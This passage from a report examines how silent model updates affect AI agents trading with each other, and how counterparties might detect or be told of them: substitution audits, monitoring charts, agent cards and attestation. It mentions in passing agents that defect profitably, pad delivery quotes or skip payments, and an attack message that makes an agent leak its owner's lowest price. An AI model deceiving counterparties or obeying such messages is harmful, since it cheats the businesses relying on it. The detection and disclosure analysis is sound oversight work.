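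However, the market would have bad updates more often. If each update has a 1% chance of going wrong, and all ten models update once in the same quarter, the chance that at least one goes wrong is nearly 10%. Whether ten small shocks are better than one large one depends on whether the market can recover between them. The small shocks are usually better where cooperation collapses below a threshold.

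Each company also has a reason to choose the best available model, even if the market would be safer with more variety. The restaurant chain can protect itself a little by keeping a second supplier whose agent runs on a different model, if it can find out which model each supplier uses.

### Updating in stages

A provider could move an alias for a tenth of its customers at a time, or deployers could change their pins on different dates. In the market above, where one model has a 40% share, four equal stages would lower cooperation from 62% to 57.6%, 53.2%, 48.8% and then 44.4%. An overnight update would lower it to the same level, and the last stage would set off the same collapse. Updating in stages helps only if someone notices the fall in cooperation and stops the update before the collapse begins.

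The provider could stop the rollout, but it hears mainly from its own customers. A deployer whose new model bargains harder or defects profitably has no reason to complain. Still, a staged rollout makes the damage easier to measure than pre-release testing alone, because the provider can compare updated and older agents trading in the same week. It would also need to check how those agents' counterparties fare.

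A staged rollout also creates a period when old and new versions have to deal with each other. The next table shows the estimated effect on coordination, assuming that agents pair up at random and that two versions agree as often as two different models did in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues. The second assumption probably exaggerates the effect, since successive versions are likely to be more alike than two different models.

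| Share of agents updated | Pairs on different versions | Agreement when trying to match | Agreement when trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 72% | 27% |
| 10% | 18% | 69% | 24% |
| 25% | 38% | 65% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 63% | 18% |
| 100% | 0% | 72% | 27% |

Halfway through a gradual update, agents that need to match each other's choices do worst, while agents competing for slots at the same loading dock do best. An overnight update would avoid the drop in matching, at least between agents that both receive it.

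Larger groups are more exposed to mixed versions. When 10% of agents have updated, 47% of randomly formed groups of six contain at least one updated agent. If the new version skips its last payment as Qwen did, many groups without slack would fail during the first stage of the rollout. But nearly every group would fail if all the agents switched at once, so a staged rollout would still spare some groups for a while.

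The mixed period is hardest to justify when each version works well with itself but badly with the other, as can happen with conventions. It may also last longer than the rollout. Ashery and colleagues found that a committed minority too small to convert everyone else leaves a population with two conventions in use. Deployers who pin an old snapshot for months could have a similar effect.

The first stage of a rollout might update too few agents to change a convention, and a later stage might update enough to change it for everybody. But updated agents that have a record of the old convention may return to it, unlike a committed minority, which keeps using the new one.

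It would be better to update trading partners together, one group of companies at a time. Most pairs would then run the same version, and each stage would still affect only a small part of the market. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) discusses failures of similar models, or "monoculture collapse", within an organisation that controls all its agents. Such an organisation could plan its updates this way. But in an open market, the provider doesn't usually know who trades with whom, and the partners may use different providers.

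Deployers could also draw the wrong conclusion from a mixed period. In the game with the shared pool, a player who pays less than the others in its group always does at least as well as they do, whether or not the group reaches its target. A deployer who compares its new agent with the rest of the group would therefore favour whichever version pays least.

Huynh and colleagues simulated populations in which agents copy those that earn more. In a single group of six, copying favoured Qwen. When the risk of disaster was 90%, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model was chosen at random. With 30 agents mixing across groups, copying favoured the Gemini model at moderate and high risk, because its success in other groups also counted. A provider deciding whether to continue a rollout would learn more by comparing the results of whole groups than by checking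 which version earned more inside them.

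## Can a counterparty tell that the model has changed?

Several precautions described so far, such as discounting a supplier's old record, depend on knowing when a model was updated. When the supplier doesn't say, the other agents in the chain have to work out the date from the messages its agent sends.

Researchers have developed tests for a similar problem. Many companies buy access to language models through relays, which are resellers that pass each request on to a model and return the answer. A relay can charge for an expensive model while using a cheap one, and the customer sees only text. An auditor can check for this with a statistical test:

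1. Put a set of questions to a trusted copy of the model and store the answers as a reference.
2. Put the same questions to the suspect service.
3. Calculate how likely such a large difference would be if both sets of answers came from the same distribution.
4. Raise an alarm if that probability is below a chosen limit, usually 5%.

This is a black-box audit, because the auditor sees only the system's answers. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use very simple questions, such as asking a model to pick a letter, a number or a colour from a list. Suppose the real model picks seven in 70% of 1,000 reference replies, and the suspect service picks it in only 20 of 50. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 audits. Miao and colleagues ask five such questions 50 times each, which costs between $0.003 and $0.048 per audit.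 For the four models they examined most closely, more than 99.5% of the test's decisions were correct.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* ("Knowledge Boundary as Fingerprint"; Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies models by their answers to questions about obscure facts. Nearly every model gives the correct boiling point of water, so that question can't separate one model from another. If a compound is too obscure, a model may give a different answer each time. The useful facts lie between these extremes, where a model keeps giving the same answer while other models often give another. GPT-5.4, for example, puts the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane at 126 °C. The answer doesn't have to be correct, because the test only checks whether the suspect service repeats it.

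In a comparison of four models, each repeated its own earlier answers to questions about moderately obscure facts 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models gave the same answers 44% to 79% of the time. On common facts, the other models matched 78% to 96% of the answers. On the most obscure facts, each model repeated its own answers only 39% to 45% of the time.

An audit of a relay that claims to serve Claude Sonnet 4.6 works as follows:

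1. The auditor asks the real Sonnet 4.6 to propose facts with numerical answers in 15 fields, such as boiling points, chromosome counts and the release years of programming languages.
2. The auditor can drop facts on which a small, cheap model gives the same answer, then asks Sonnet the rest again under varied settings and keeps those it answers consistently. This left 224 questions.
3. The auditor asks Sonnet all 224 again. It departed from its stored answers 1.3% of the time, or three times. Three errors are too few to fix the true rate, so the test uses the upper end of a 99% confidence bound, which is about 4.4%.
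4. The auditor puts the questions to the relay, in batches of ten, and counts the answers that differ. Small differences don't count, such as up to 3 °C for a boiling point.
5. The test raises an alarm if a model with a 4.4% error rate would produce that many differences less than 5% of the time. With 224 usable answers, this takes 16 differences.

Fang and colleagues tested every pairing of 16 models. The test caught all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price class, and gave no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself. They then audited 28 relay services on six platforms. The test flagged seven, although two were close to the limit. Six of those seven sold Claude models. One service that claimed to sell Claude Opus 4.6 gave a different answer 47.9% of the time. The test can't show what caused the differences.

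The audits are cheap. In September 2026, one audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, excluding question preparation. Preparing questions for six flagship models had cost $7.07 in May.

A cheating relay usually switches to a weaker model, but an update usually switches to a stronger one. A stronger replacement is harder to catch because it may answer the same obscure questions correctly. The test missed 13 of the 85 substitutions in which the replacement came from a higher price class. All 13 involved one of three smaller models with at most 115 questions each, and ten involved GPT-4.1 Nano. The test did detect the switch from GLM-4.7 to GLM-5, which is closer to a real update than most of the pairings.

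Fang and colleagues may also have detected some silent changes. From March 2026 they repeatedly asked 16 services the same questions, and all of them stayed consistent for seven weeks. In the ninth week, one large Qwen model's error rate rose from 1.7% to 7.8%, and the same shift appeared on the developer's own service. When they retested 11 services in September, GLM-5's error rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. They didn't establish whether the models, the serving set-ups or something else had changed.

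A change that affects only some requests is harder to detect. In simulations with two rounds of questions, the test caught 95% of cases only when a substitute model answered a large enough share of requests, and that minimum ranged from 15% to 55% depending on the models. The test would probably have missed Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 when the fault affected 0.8% of requests, and might have missed it even at the peak of 16%.

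### Allowing for honest differences

Two other tests use ordinary questions, which a dishonest service can't easily recognise as an audit. Both require a local copy of the model, so they work only for models whose weights are public.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, collect one reply to each of 100 questions from the suspect service and 100 replies to each from the local copy. They score every reply by where its words tend to rank in the local model's list of likely next words. For each question, they then rank the suspect reply's score among the 100 local ones. If both services run the same model, the suspect reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If too many suspect replies land near the top, the bottom or the middle, the two services differ. The test was good at detecting a different model but mostly missed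 versions of the same model that store the weights at 8-bit precision to save money.

An honest company may serve a model differently from the auditor's copy, for instance at another temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to allow for this by measuring how surprising each of 200 replies would be if the claimed model had written it, then adjusting a single temperature so that the batch as a whole looks typical. An honest difference in settings should shift all the replies together, so the adjustment removes most of it, but replies from a substitute should still stand out individually. The paper sets the number of surprising replies allowed before an alarm by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. In one of the four set-ups, more than seven out of 200 triggered an alarm.

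The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on any of 26 honest services. When a substitute wrote 10% of the replies, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 comparisons. The hardest substitute to catch was the previous release of the same model, which is also the case most like an update. When Qwen3.6-27B wrote 10% of the replies in place of Qwen3.8-27B, the detection rate ranged from zero to 69%, depending on who served the older model and how long the replies were. The study comes from a company, TokenRhythm Technologies, and only tested substitutes that wrote at most a quarter of the replies. An update usually changes the model behind every reply, and the temperature adjustment might then hide part of the change.

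None of the tests can account for every difference that has a cause other than a change of model. The next table shows how often they raised an alarm when only the model's instructions or settings had changed.

| Test | What changed | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts (KBF) | Role instructions, retrieved text and temperature, on five models | 0 of 30 |
| Obscure facts (KBF) | An instruction to give approximate answers, on three models | 1 of 3 |
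| Rank-based test | Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules | 86% to 90%, averaged over all shares of affected replies |
| API-TAIL | A system prompt that the service openly adds | 79% with short replies, 99% with long ones |
| Simple choices | Minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | At most 31% |
| Simple choices | A neutral persona or a long neutral context, with GPT-6 Sol | 100% |

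KBF's advantage probably comes from its questions. Telling a model to act as a finance officer shouldn't change its answer about a boiling point, but it may well change which number the model picks when any would do. Miao and colleagues warn that a black-box test alone can't distinguish a change of model from a change in retrieval, tools or other parts of the serving set-up.

### Testing from the other side of a deal

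The restaurant chain is in a worse position to detect a change than a relay's customer. The customer knows which model the relay claims to serve and can usually buy reference answers from the model's provider. The supplier has never promised the chain any particular model. Even if the chain knew the model's name, it couldn't reproduce the supplier's system prompt, tools and memory.

The chain could record the agent's answers to a set of questions in the first month, then ask the same questions again later and compare the answers. It wouldn't need to know the model's name, but it would have to start before the update. It also couldn't change the agent's temperature to find out which answers are stable.

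The chain would then have to get the supplier's agent to answer. KBF's 224 questions for Sonnet 4.6 take 23 batches. If the chain attached one batch to each weekly top-up order, a single audit would last 23 weeks, and an alias that moves to a new model every six weeks would have moved three times by the end. Sending all the batches in one afternoon would be quicker, but the supplier pays for every reply and may have told its agent to discuss only packaging. An agent that can search the web might also look up the boiling points, and its answers would reveal little about its model.

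Some evidence suggests that agents can be audited through their normal interface. Fang and colleagues sent their questions through three coding agents, one of which adds about 30 kilobytes of its own instructions, and correctly found no change in any of the four combinations of agent and model. So a long system prompt doesn't necessarily disguise the model. But in the agent tests they checked only for false alarms, not whether they could detect a different model behind the same agent. The questions also came from the agents' users, not from a counterparty.

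The chain can still look for changes in the messages it receives anyway. Suppose delivery quotes have averaged six days with a standard deviation of 1.5 days, and a new model adds one day to each. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at a 5% false-alarm rate, the chain needs about 14 quotes, which is more than a year of monthly orders. A jump to eleven days would stand out in the first quote, but a busy factory could also cause that.

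### How many alarms would be real?

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if updates are rare. Suppose the chance of an update is 2% in any week, which is about one a year. The chain runs a test every week that catches 95% of updates and raises a false alarm in 5% of weeks without one. In 10,000 such weeks:

- 200 contain an update, and the test catches 190 of them.
- 9,800 contain no update, but the test raises an alarm in 490 of them.

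Only 190 of the 680 alarms, or about 28%, are real. The chain can put much more trust in a week without an alarm, since only about one such week in 930 includes an update.

The 2% figure is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The table gives the share of alarms that are real for other update rates and false-alarm rates, still assuming that 95% of updates are caught.

| How often the model changes | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 20% false alarms |
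|---|---|---|---|
| About once a year | 66% | 28% | 9% |
| Once a quarter | 89% | 61% | 28% |
| Every six weeks | 95% | 79% | 49% |

A false-alarm rate of 5% is not too pessimistic. KBF raised no alarms in 44 checks of unchanged models (16 in the original tests and 28 in September 2026), but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6.6%. A counterparty working through a system prompt and tools would probably do worse.

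Acting on every alarm would be expensive. In the top-up example, each false alarm could cost the buying agent €2,200 in standby orders. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would get about two and a half a year, costing up to €5,600, which is more than the €5,000 it would lose by making two emergency purchases after a harmful update. If it mistook a false alarm for a defection and retaliated, it could also damage the relationship.

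The chain could run a second test before acting. If the errors in the two tests were independent, 88% of the alarms that both tests raised would be real. But the errors would be independent only if the false alarms came from random variation in the answers. If the supplier had told its agent to reply more briefly, that instruction would still apply during the second test and would probably cause the same false alarm.

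### When behaviour drifts

The chain's test also needs a rule for what counts as normal, because honest agents also change as they add notes to their memory, learn from other agents and respond to new conditions. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) studies this problem in simulated groups of agents. A control chart is a method from manufacturing that raises an alarm when a measurement strays too far from its usual range.

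Helm and colleagues compared two kinds of chart for monitoring a group of agents. One used a fixed range of usual behaviour, taken from an early period, and it repeatedly raised alarms as the agents learned. The other kept updating the range from recent behaviour. It allowed for learning and detected an agent that turned harmful quickly, but could miss one that did so slowly. Helm and colleagues suspect that every monitor faces this trade-off, though they haven't proved it. Their monitor could also question every agent in the group at any time, which a counterparty can't do.

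The same trade-off would affect the chain's records. Suppose the chain wants an alarm when a quote is more than three days above normal, and the supplier's agent adds half a day to its quote each month. If normal is fixed at six days, the alarm goes off in the seventh month. If normal is the average of the previous six quotes, each new quote is at most 1.75 days above it, so the alarm never goes off, even when the quote reaches eleven days.

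A model update is usually sudden, so an adaptive chart should detect a large change. But the chart's baseline soon shifts to match the new behaviour. After six quotes of eleven days, eleven days counts as normal, and the chart would raise an alarm only if the supplier became slower still.

### A new model or a change that matters?

The chain cares about prices, delivery times and whether "agreed in principle" means yes, not about which model writes its quotes, so a good test for it would look for changes in that behaviour. A relay's customer has paid for a particular model and needs a test that can identify it, because a substitution is a problem even if the answers are just as good.

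| What changed at the supplier | A test like KBF | What the chain experiences |
|---|---|---|
| New model, same behaviour in trade | Alarm | No difference |
| New model that pads delivery times | Alarm | Longer quotes |
| Same model, new instruction to protect margins | Probably no alarm | Higher prices or longer quotes |
| Same model and instructions, busy factory | No alarm | Longer quotes |

KBF's tolerance of different system prompts helps the relay's customer but is a weakness for the chain, because the supplier's instructions may affect a negotiation as much as its model does. A more sensitive test would detect a new instruction, but it would also detect a harmless change of tone.

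Harmless updates make the alarms even less useful. If one update in five changes something the chain relies on, and the test detects all updates equally well, only about 6% of the alarms in the weekly example come from such an update.

The chain could instead test the habits it depends on. Suppose the old version of the supplier's agent asked for clarification of 95% of ambiguous orders, and a new version asks about only 20%. The buying agent could send two ambiguous orders for which either reading would be acceptable. The chance that neither order prompts a question is 0.25% with the old version and 64% with the new one. These are ordinary orders, so the supplier has no reason to refuse them, and the result is useful whether the cause is a new model, a new prompt or a broken tool.

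Such checks cover only the habits the chain knows about. If the chain has never noticed that its buying agent takes the last number in a message as the price, it won't test for that. An alarm about the model would at least give the chain a reason to read the next few quotes itself, including the parts nobody had thought to check.

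## What should an agent disclose about its version?

The chain could stop guessing if its supplier told it whenever the agent changed. Few companies do anything like this, and many agents don't even disclose that they are AI.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. For 21 of them, they found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. They also looked at how agents identify themselves to the systems they contact:

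- Seven agents publish a range of network addresses and a stable user-agent string, the line of text with which a program introduces itself to a website.
- Six use a string like the Chrome browser's, so their traffic looks like a person's.
- One, ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests, so a website can verify where they came from.
- Six support A2A, all of them business platforms, while 20 support MCP.

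Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and didn't test the agents, so some agents may disclose more than the study found. But even ChatGPT Agent's signature shows only which product sent a request, so it would still be valid after OpenAI replaced the model.

Model providers disclose more, but not to counterparties. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine providers. All offer versioned model names, five document snapshots that customers can pin, and two publish a central list of which snapshot each alias points to. None gives outsiders a way to connect a reply to the safety evaluation of the exact model that wrote it. The names can confuse even specialists. Abraham and Bucknall give `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an example of an alias, but Anthropic says it is a snapshot.

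By one definition, an update is silent only if the provider hasn't publicly linked the change to a named version and a date. A provider could therefore make no silent updates and still leave the chain uninformed, because a public changelog doesn't reveal which model the chain's supplier uses.

### The version number in an agent card

The agent card is the obvious place for a supplier to announce a change. In version 1.0 of A2A, every card must have a `version` field, which the specification defines only as "The version of the agent", with examples such as 1.0.0. The protocol version has a separate field. The card's optional `provider` field names the organisation that offers the agent (the packaging supplier, say), not the company that trained the model.

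No field in the A2A agent card names the model. Storyteq, a software vendor, tells developers not to expect a field for model selection. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation describes what an agent calls inside its own process as "exactly what A2A does not describe". The omission is deliberate, since the protocol lets agents work together without exposing how they work.

The specification's rules for agent cards don't cover when a deployer should raise the version number, and they don't require it to announce a change. The supplier could replace its agent's model every six weeks and leave the card at 1.0.0 for years.

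A buying agent that wants to watch for changes can use the card's caching rules:

1. The buying agent downloads the card, along with a short tag that the supplier's server should derive from the version number or from a hash of the card (a code computed from its contents).
2. The agent keeps its copy until it expires. specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, a guide for developers, suggests an hour.
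3. The agent then sends the tag back and asks whether the card has changed.
4. If the tag still matches, the agent keeps its copy. Otherwise it downloads the new card.

This works only if the supplier edits its card when it changes its model. A tag based on the card's contents will also change when someone corrects a spelling mistake in the description, so the buying agent should compare the version numbers. Even then, the buying agent could negotiate with a new model for up to an hour before its copy of the card expired.

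Suppliers can sign their agent cards, but don't have to. A signature shows who published the card and that nobody has altered its contents, including the version number, but not that the number is up to date. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that agent cards are self-declared, and that today's credentials authenticate the container of an agent's identity, not the model or system prompt inside.

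A2A lets deployers disclose more by defining extensions to the card, attaching extra data to any message, or giving a fuller card to clients that log in. The chain and its supplier could also agree, without a new protocol, to raise the version number whenever the model changes.

### Proposals for identifying agents

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's conversation with it. The identifier can be a random string, and it comes with attributes such as test results, the deployer's name or a list of past incidents. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which people can use to look up that aircraft's history and the records for every aircraft of the same type.

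For the supplier's agent, the attributes matter more than the identifier. If the identifier stays the same for seven months, it won't reveal an update during that time, and neither will the agent's name. But incident records can be attached to a dated version of a system, such as the GPT-4 of 9 April 2024, so the chain could see when its supplier's agent switched to a version with a different record. Chan and colleagues also mention, in a footnote, identifiers that cover an instance only between two points in time. If the identifier expired at each update, the chain would know that the agent had changed.

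*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that counterparties could ask for more information, such as certifications, as agents take on more complex roles. A company that deals only with agents could require an ID before interacting with one, but this would be harder for a company that also serves people through the same channel.

Other proposals would put version information elsewhere. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) would have agents send a signed header with each web request, declaring the system and its version. *AgentFacts* (2025) describes metadata that includes a version and an expiry time. Different authorities would check different parts of it, so one could confirm who runs the agent and another how well it performs. *Beyond DNS* (2025) adds a hash of the agent's list of software components and a way to revoke outdated claims. Records in *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service*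 (2025) can include a hash for each prompt template. If the supplier published only the hash of its system prompt, the chain could see that the prompt had changed but couldn't read it.

Mittal's descriptor comes closest to covering what a buyer would want to know. It can state a success rate, the source of that rate, an expiry date, where performance falls off (for instance, beyond about 8,000 tokens, or pieces of text), and which "backend version" produced the results. A label such as v3.2 would tie the results to a version without necessarily revealing whose model it was. Mittal wants to keep the format small because much more elaborate schemes for describing web services, such as OWL-S in the 2000s, were never widely adopted.

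Otsuka and colleagues describe a stricter design that puts a hash of the model's parameters into the agent's identity document, so any change to the model invalidates the identity. That would rule out a silent change of model, but other agents would stop recognizing the supplier's agent every six weeks, even if all its updates were harmless.

Official work is at an earlier stage. The US standards agency NIST took comments on its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), from 5 February to 2 April. On the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the agency describes only a potential project and is still asking what its scope should be. Galluzzo (2026) puts the number of formal responses at over 600 in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the listing for a talk on next steps scheduled for 10 November.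 Telling counterparties about updates is not among the concept paper's five focus areas, which Otsuka and colleagues list as authentication, authorisation, proof of who did what, defences against malicious prompts, and governance.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, also hosts drafts on agent identity, though these are not finished standards. One, known as AIMS, describes how to issue credentials to the running program. When Otsuka and colleagues read it, its security considerations section still contained the placeholder "TODO Security". *AgentCard* (2026), an independent draft hosted there, proposes a minimal card that agents built with any framework could publish and read.

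### Is anyone legally required to give notice?

No law in force seems to require a company to tell its counterparties that its agent's model has changed. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the rules on AI identity in five jurisdictions in April 2026 and listed no such duty.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring agents to disclose their version. From August 2026, its Article 50 requires companies to tell users that they are dealing with an AI and to mark AI-generated content. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that someone who knows they are dealing with an AI may still not know which one. China requires labels on AI-generated content and requires public AI services to register with a regulator. The United States has no federal law on AI identity, and Japan's AI Promotion Act imposes no binding obligations. Singapore has issued guidance that covers keeping a registry of trusted agents and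 checking their credentials.

Providers' duties to regulators don't ensure that counterparties learn of an update. Abraham and Bucknall find that governance frameworks often refer to a "material" or "substantial" change without clearly defining when a provider must disclose it or repeat its tests. They propose three kinds of trigger, based on what a system can do, how far its behaviour has drifted and which components have changed. But these triggers would lead to public disclosure, not notice to counterparties.

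A review of AI identity rules can't settle what contract law or the rules of a particular industry require. If the chain asks whether the agent has changed and the supplier knowingly lies, the chain may have a claim for misrepresentation in many countries. Such a claim doesn't help if the chain never asks, or if the supplier doesn't know about the change.

### Three levels of notice

A supplier could tell the other agents in the chain that something has changed, which agents share its new version, or exactly what it now runs. Each option gives them more information than the one before.

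| Notice | What the chain sees | What the chain can do |
|---|---|---|
| Change counter | The number goes from 14 to 15 | Date the change, start a new record, confirm standing terms, test the habits it relies on |
| Opaque identifier | The string changes from `k7f2` to `m9qa`, which another supplier also uses | Also combine evidence from agents on the same version, spot suppliers that share one, and recognise a return to an old version |
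| Named version with test results | The model's name, plus results on relevant tasks | Also estimate how the agent will behave before the first deal, and look up known faults |

Even a simple change counter makes testing far more efficient, because it shows when an update happened. Suppose, as in the monitoring example, that 2% of weeks contain an update and one update in five affects behavior the chain relies on. The chain has a test of that behavior that catches 95% of harmful changes and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The next table compares running the test every week for 10,000 weeks with running it only when the counter changes.

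| | Every week | Only after a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 10,000 | 200 |
| Harmful updates caught | 38 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| False alarms | 498 | 8 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 7% | 83% |

The chain catches the same number of harmful updates with a fiftieth of the testing and hardly any false alarms. A harmless update might set off the test more often than an ordinary week would, for example by changing the tone of the messages. But even if 20% of harmless updates set off the test, 54% of the alarms would be real.

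These figures assume that the counter changes at every update. A supplier can report only the changes it knows about, but providers sometimes move an alias or change the serving set-up without the supplier noticing. To cover those changes, the provider could include its own counter with each reply from the model, and the supplier's control code could pass it on automatically, so nobody at the supplier would have to read a changelog.

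An opaque identifier lets the chain learn from several agents at once. If four suppliers' agents moved together to a version that adds a day to delivery times, the chain would collect the 14 or so quotes it needs to detect the change within four months instead of more than a year. It could also discover that its main and backup suppliers' agents run on the same version, so one update could slow both.

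The identifier would also help when a provider reverses an update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. It would return to its old value, so the chain could go back to relying on the old record, whereas a counter would go up again as if another new version had arrived.

Identifiers that show whether two suppliers use the same model, without revealing which one, would have to come from the model's provider, because strings that suppliers chose themselves would never match. The provider couldn't just hash the model's public name, since anyone could hash all the known names and look for a match. Even a random string wouldn't stay secret for long if every deployer using the model could see it. The provider could give each counterparty a different set of strings, so that each could compare its own suppliers but couldn't look up their models on a public list. But the provider would then have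 to learn who trades with whom.

A named version is most useful before there is any experience with it. From the name, the chain could tell whether its supplier had moved from one Sonnet to a similar one or from GPT-4o Mini to the far less cooperative GPT-5 Mini, two updates that would look the same with a counter.

The name doesn't reveal the system prompt, though, and published results may not cover what the chain needs to know. Seven of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall scored publish quantitative safety results, but the chain can't learn from a safety test whether a model pads its delivery estimates. Outsiders could run more relevant tests, but six of the nine have terms of service that restrict benchmarking, or that limit competitive use in ways that may discourage it. The supplier would help more by reporting results from its own trials, such as how many of 200 simulated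 orders the new version quoted correctly.

### Secrecy, attacks and rehearsal

Most objections to disclosure are to naming the model. Competitors who know the version can tell which model the supplier chose and roughly what it pays per message. But suppliers often have less to hide than they might think, since Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in the Index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A supplier could also use what Chan and colleagues call selective disclosure and give the name only to established customers.

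A counter reveals much less, but if it changed on the same five days as OpenAI's `chat-latest`, the chain could make a good guess at the model. The supplier could make the pattern harder to spot by reporting updates late, though the chain would then lose the early warning that makes the counter useful.

The security objection is stronger. Suppose an attacker has found a message that makes one version reveal its owner's lowest price, and 5% of agents run that version. An attacker who can't tell which agents those are needs an average of 20 attempts per success, and each failure may alert someone. If agents disclose their version names, the attacker can contact only the vulnerable ones. Opaque identifiers help the attacker almost as much, because after one success they can look for agents with the same identifier as the first victim.

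One reply is that secrecy is a poor defence and honest counterparties also need the information. Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't know that a system is unusually vulnerable to attack, and so can't take precautions or refuse to deal with it. The chain would want to know if outsiders could take over its supplier's agent and send it false invoices. I think this justifies warning customers about a serious weakness, but not publishing every agent's version. An attacker who sees a counter learns only that the agent has changed recently and might not be fully tested.

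A buyer that knows the supplier's model could also practise on its own copy, perhaps running a thousand negotiations overnight to find the opening message that wins the largest discount. Tuning a message to a known model can work, as it did for the mousepad title in the mock shop, but most of the rewrites there made no significant difference. The buyer's copy would also lack the supplier's system prompt, costs and price floor.

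Even with an opaque identifier, the buyer could practise on a smaller supplier whose agent has the same identifier. That would be slower and riskier than using a private copy, since each attempt would be a real negotiation. A counter wouldn't help the buyer find a matching agent to practise on.

### Prejudice against cheaper models

If agents name their models, some customers may refuse to deal with the cheaper ones. A small supplier that runs a budget model could lose orders even if its agent quotes accurately every time. After results like those of *Project Deal*, other customers might seek out sellers with cheap models, hoping to exploit their weaker agents for a bargain.

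Test results are the best answer to the first problem, because a customer that sees 198 correct quotes out of 200 doesn't have to judge an agent by the name of its budget model. But the results could worsen the second problem if they showed that the agent gives in easily. An opaque identifier can also create prejudice, because one supplier's badly written prompt may spoil the reputation of every agent on the same version.

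If an agent discloses only a count of its updates, customers can't discriminate by price or brand, but they may avoid suppliers that update often. Those suppliers might be the most careful ones, if many of their updates fix faults.

### Too many notices

This objection is strongest against the bare counter. If the chain had ten suppliers, and each got a new model every six weeks and edited its system prompt once a week, the chain would receive about 87 notices of new models and 520 of new prompts a year. If one new model in five and one new prompt in fifty affected something the chain relied on, about 28 of the 607 notices would matter, or one in 22, and people would soon stop reading the notices.

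But people don't have to read them. The buying agent can run its tests whenever a version number changes and involve a manager only if something fails. It would also help if the supplier raised the first part of its version number for a new model and the second for a new prompt. The chain could then test thoroughly after the 87 model changes and only spot-check the rest.

The supplier doesn't know what its customers rely on, so it can't reliably tell which changes are important to them. When the new version dropped the expiry line from its quotes, the supplier could have run every test it had and found nothing wrong. A rule that every new model counts as a change would produce many more notices than announcing only the changes the supplier considers important, but the supplier could follow it without guessing what its customers need.

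## Can a version claim be proved to a stranger?

Even if the agent card is signed, the chain still relies on its supplier to keep the version number up to date. To trust the number, the chain would need evidence beyond the supplier's own word, such as a report signed by protected hardware, a mathematical proof that a particular model wrote a reply, or a statement from somebody with less to gain from hiding the change.

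### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. Otsuka and colleagues explain that not even the hardware's owner can read or alter what runs inside. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* adds that a TEE disables debugging tools, which an operator could otherwise use to watch or change the program.

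Suppose the supplier runs its agent on an open model inside a TEE. The chain could check the version as follows:

1. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it is about to run. That software then hashes the weight file and the system prompt before loading them.
2. The chain's software sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and asks for a report.
3. The hardware puts the hashes and the nonce in a report and signs it with a key rooted in the chip.
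4. The chain checks the signature against certificates from the chip's manufacturer.
5. It compares each hash with the value it expects, and the nonce with the one it sent.
6. It reads from the report the public half of a key that the protected machine created for itself. The agent signs its later messages with the private half, which never leaves the machine.

Without the nonce, the supplier could send a genuine report from last month. Without the key in the last step, it could show a report from a machine running the claimed version and produce its quotes on a different one. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a tighter link, in which the report includes a hash of a specific input and its output.

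Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the report should cover both the main processor and the GPU. Intel says checking both is more secure than checking the GPU alone. Cohere, a model provider that offers such reports to its customers, says they show whether the hardware is genuine, securely configured and running the expected code.

The weights must be checked separately because the hardware measures the machine as it starts, usually before the model loads. COCOON's *GPU Confidential Computing* explains that models are too large to include in Intel's measurement, so COCOON checks them against a known hash. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves models from TEEs, publishes a commitment to the weights, a short code that fixes which weights it must use. Tinfoil binds the commitment to the server, and customers' software can verify it on every request.

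A hash check is useful only if the supplier can't remove it. In a prototype from *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026), the developer signs a hash of the weight file, and the serving software won't load a file that doesn't match. A dishonest supplier running that software on an ordinary machine could delete the check. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), deleting it would change the software's hash, and the chain would detect the change.

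### What a failed check looks like

Suppose the supplier adds "allow five extra days" to its agent's system prompt and changes nothing else. The table shows what the chain might see, using invented four-character hashes (real ones are much longer).

| Part | Expected hash | Reported hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control code | `a41c` | `a41c` | Match |
| Weights | `7be0` | `7be0` | Match |
| System prompt | `93d2` | `1f58` | No match |

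If the supplier had switched to a newer model instead, the weights row would have failed. The chain learns which part changed but not by how much, because correcting a comma changes the hash as completely as adding five days does.

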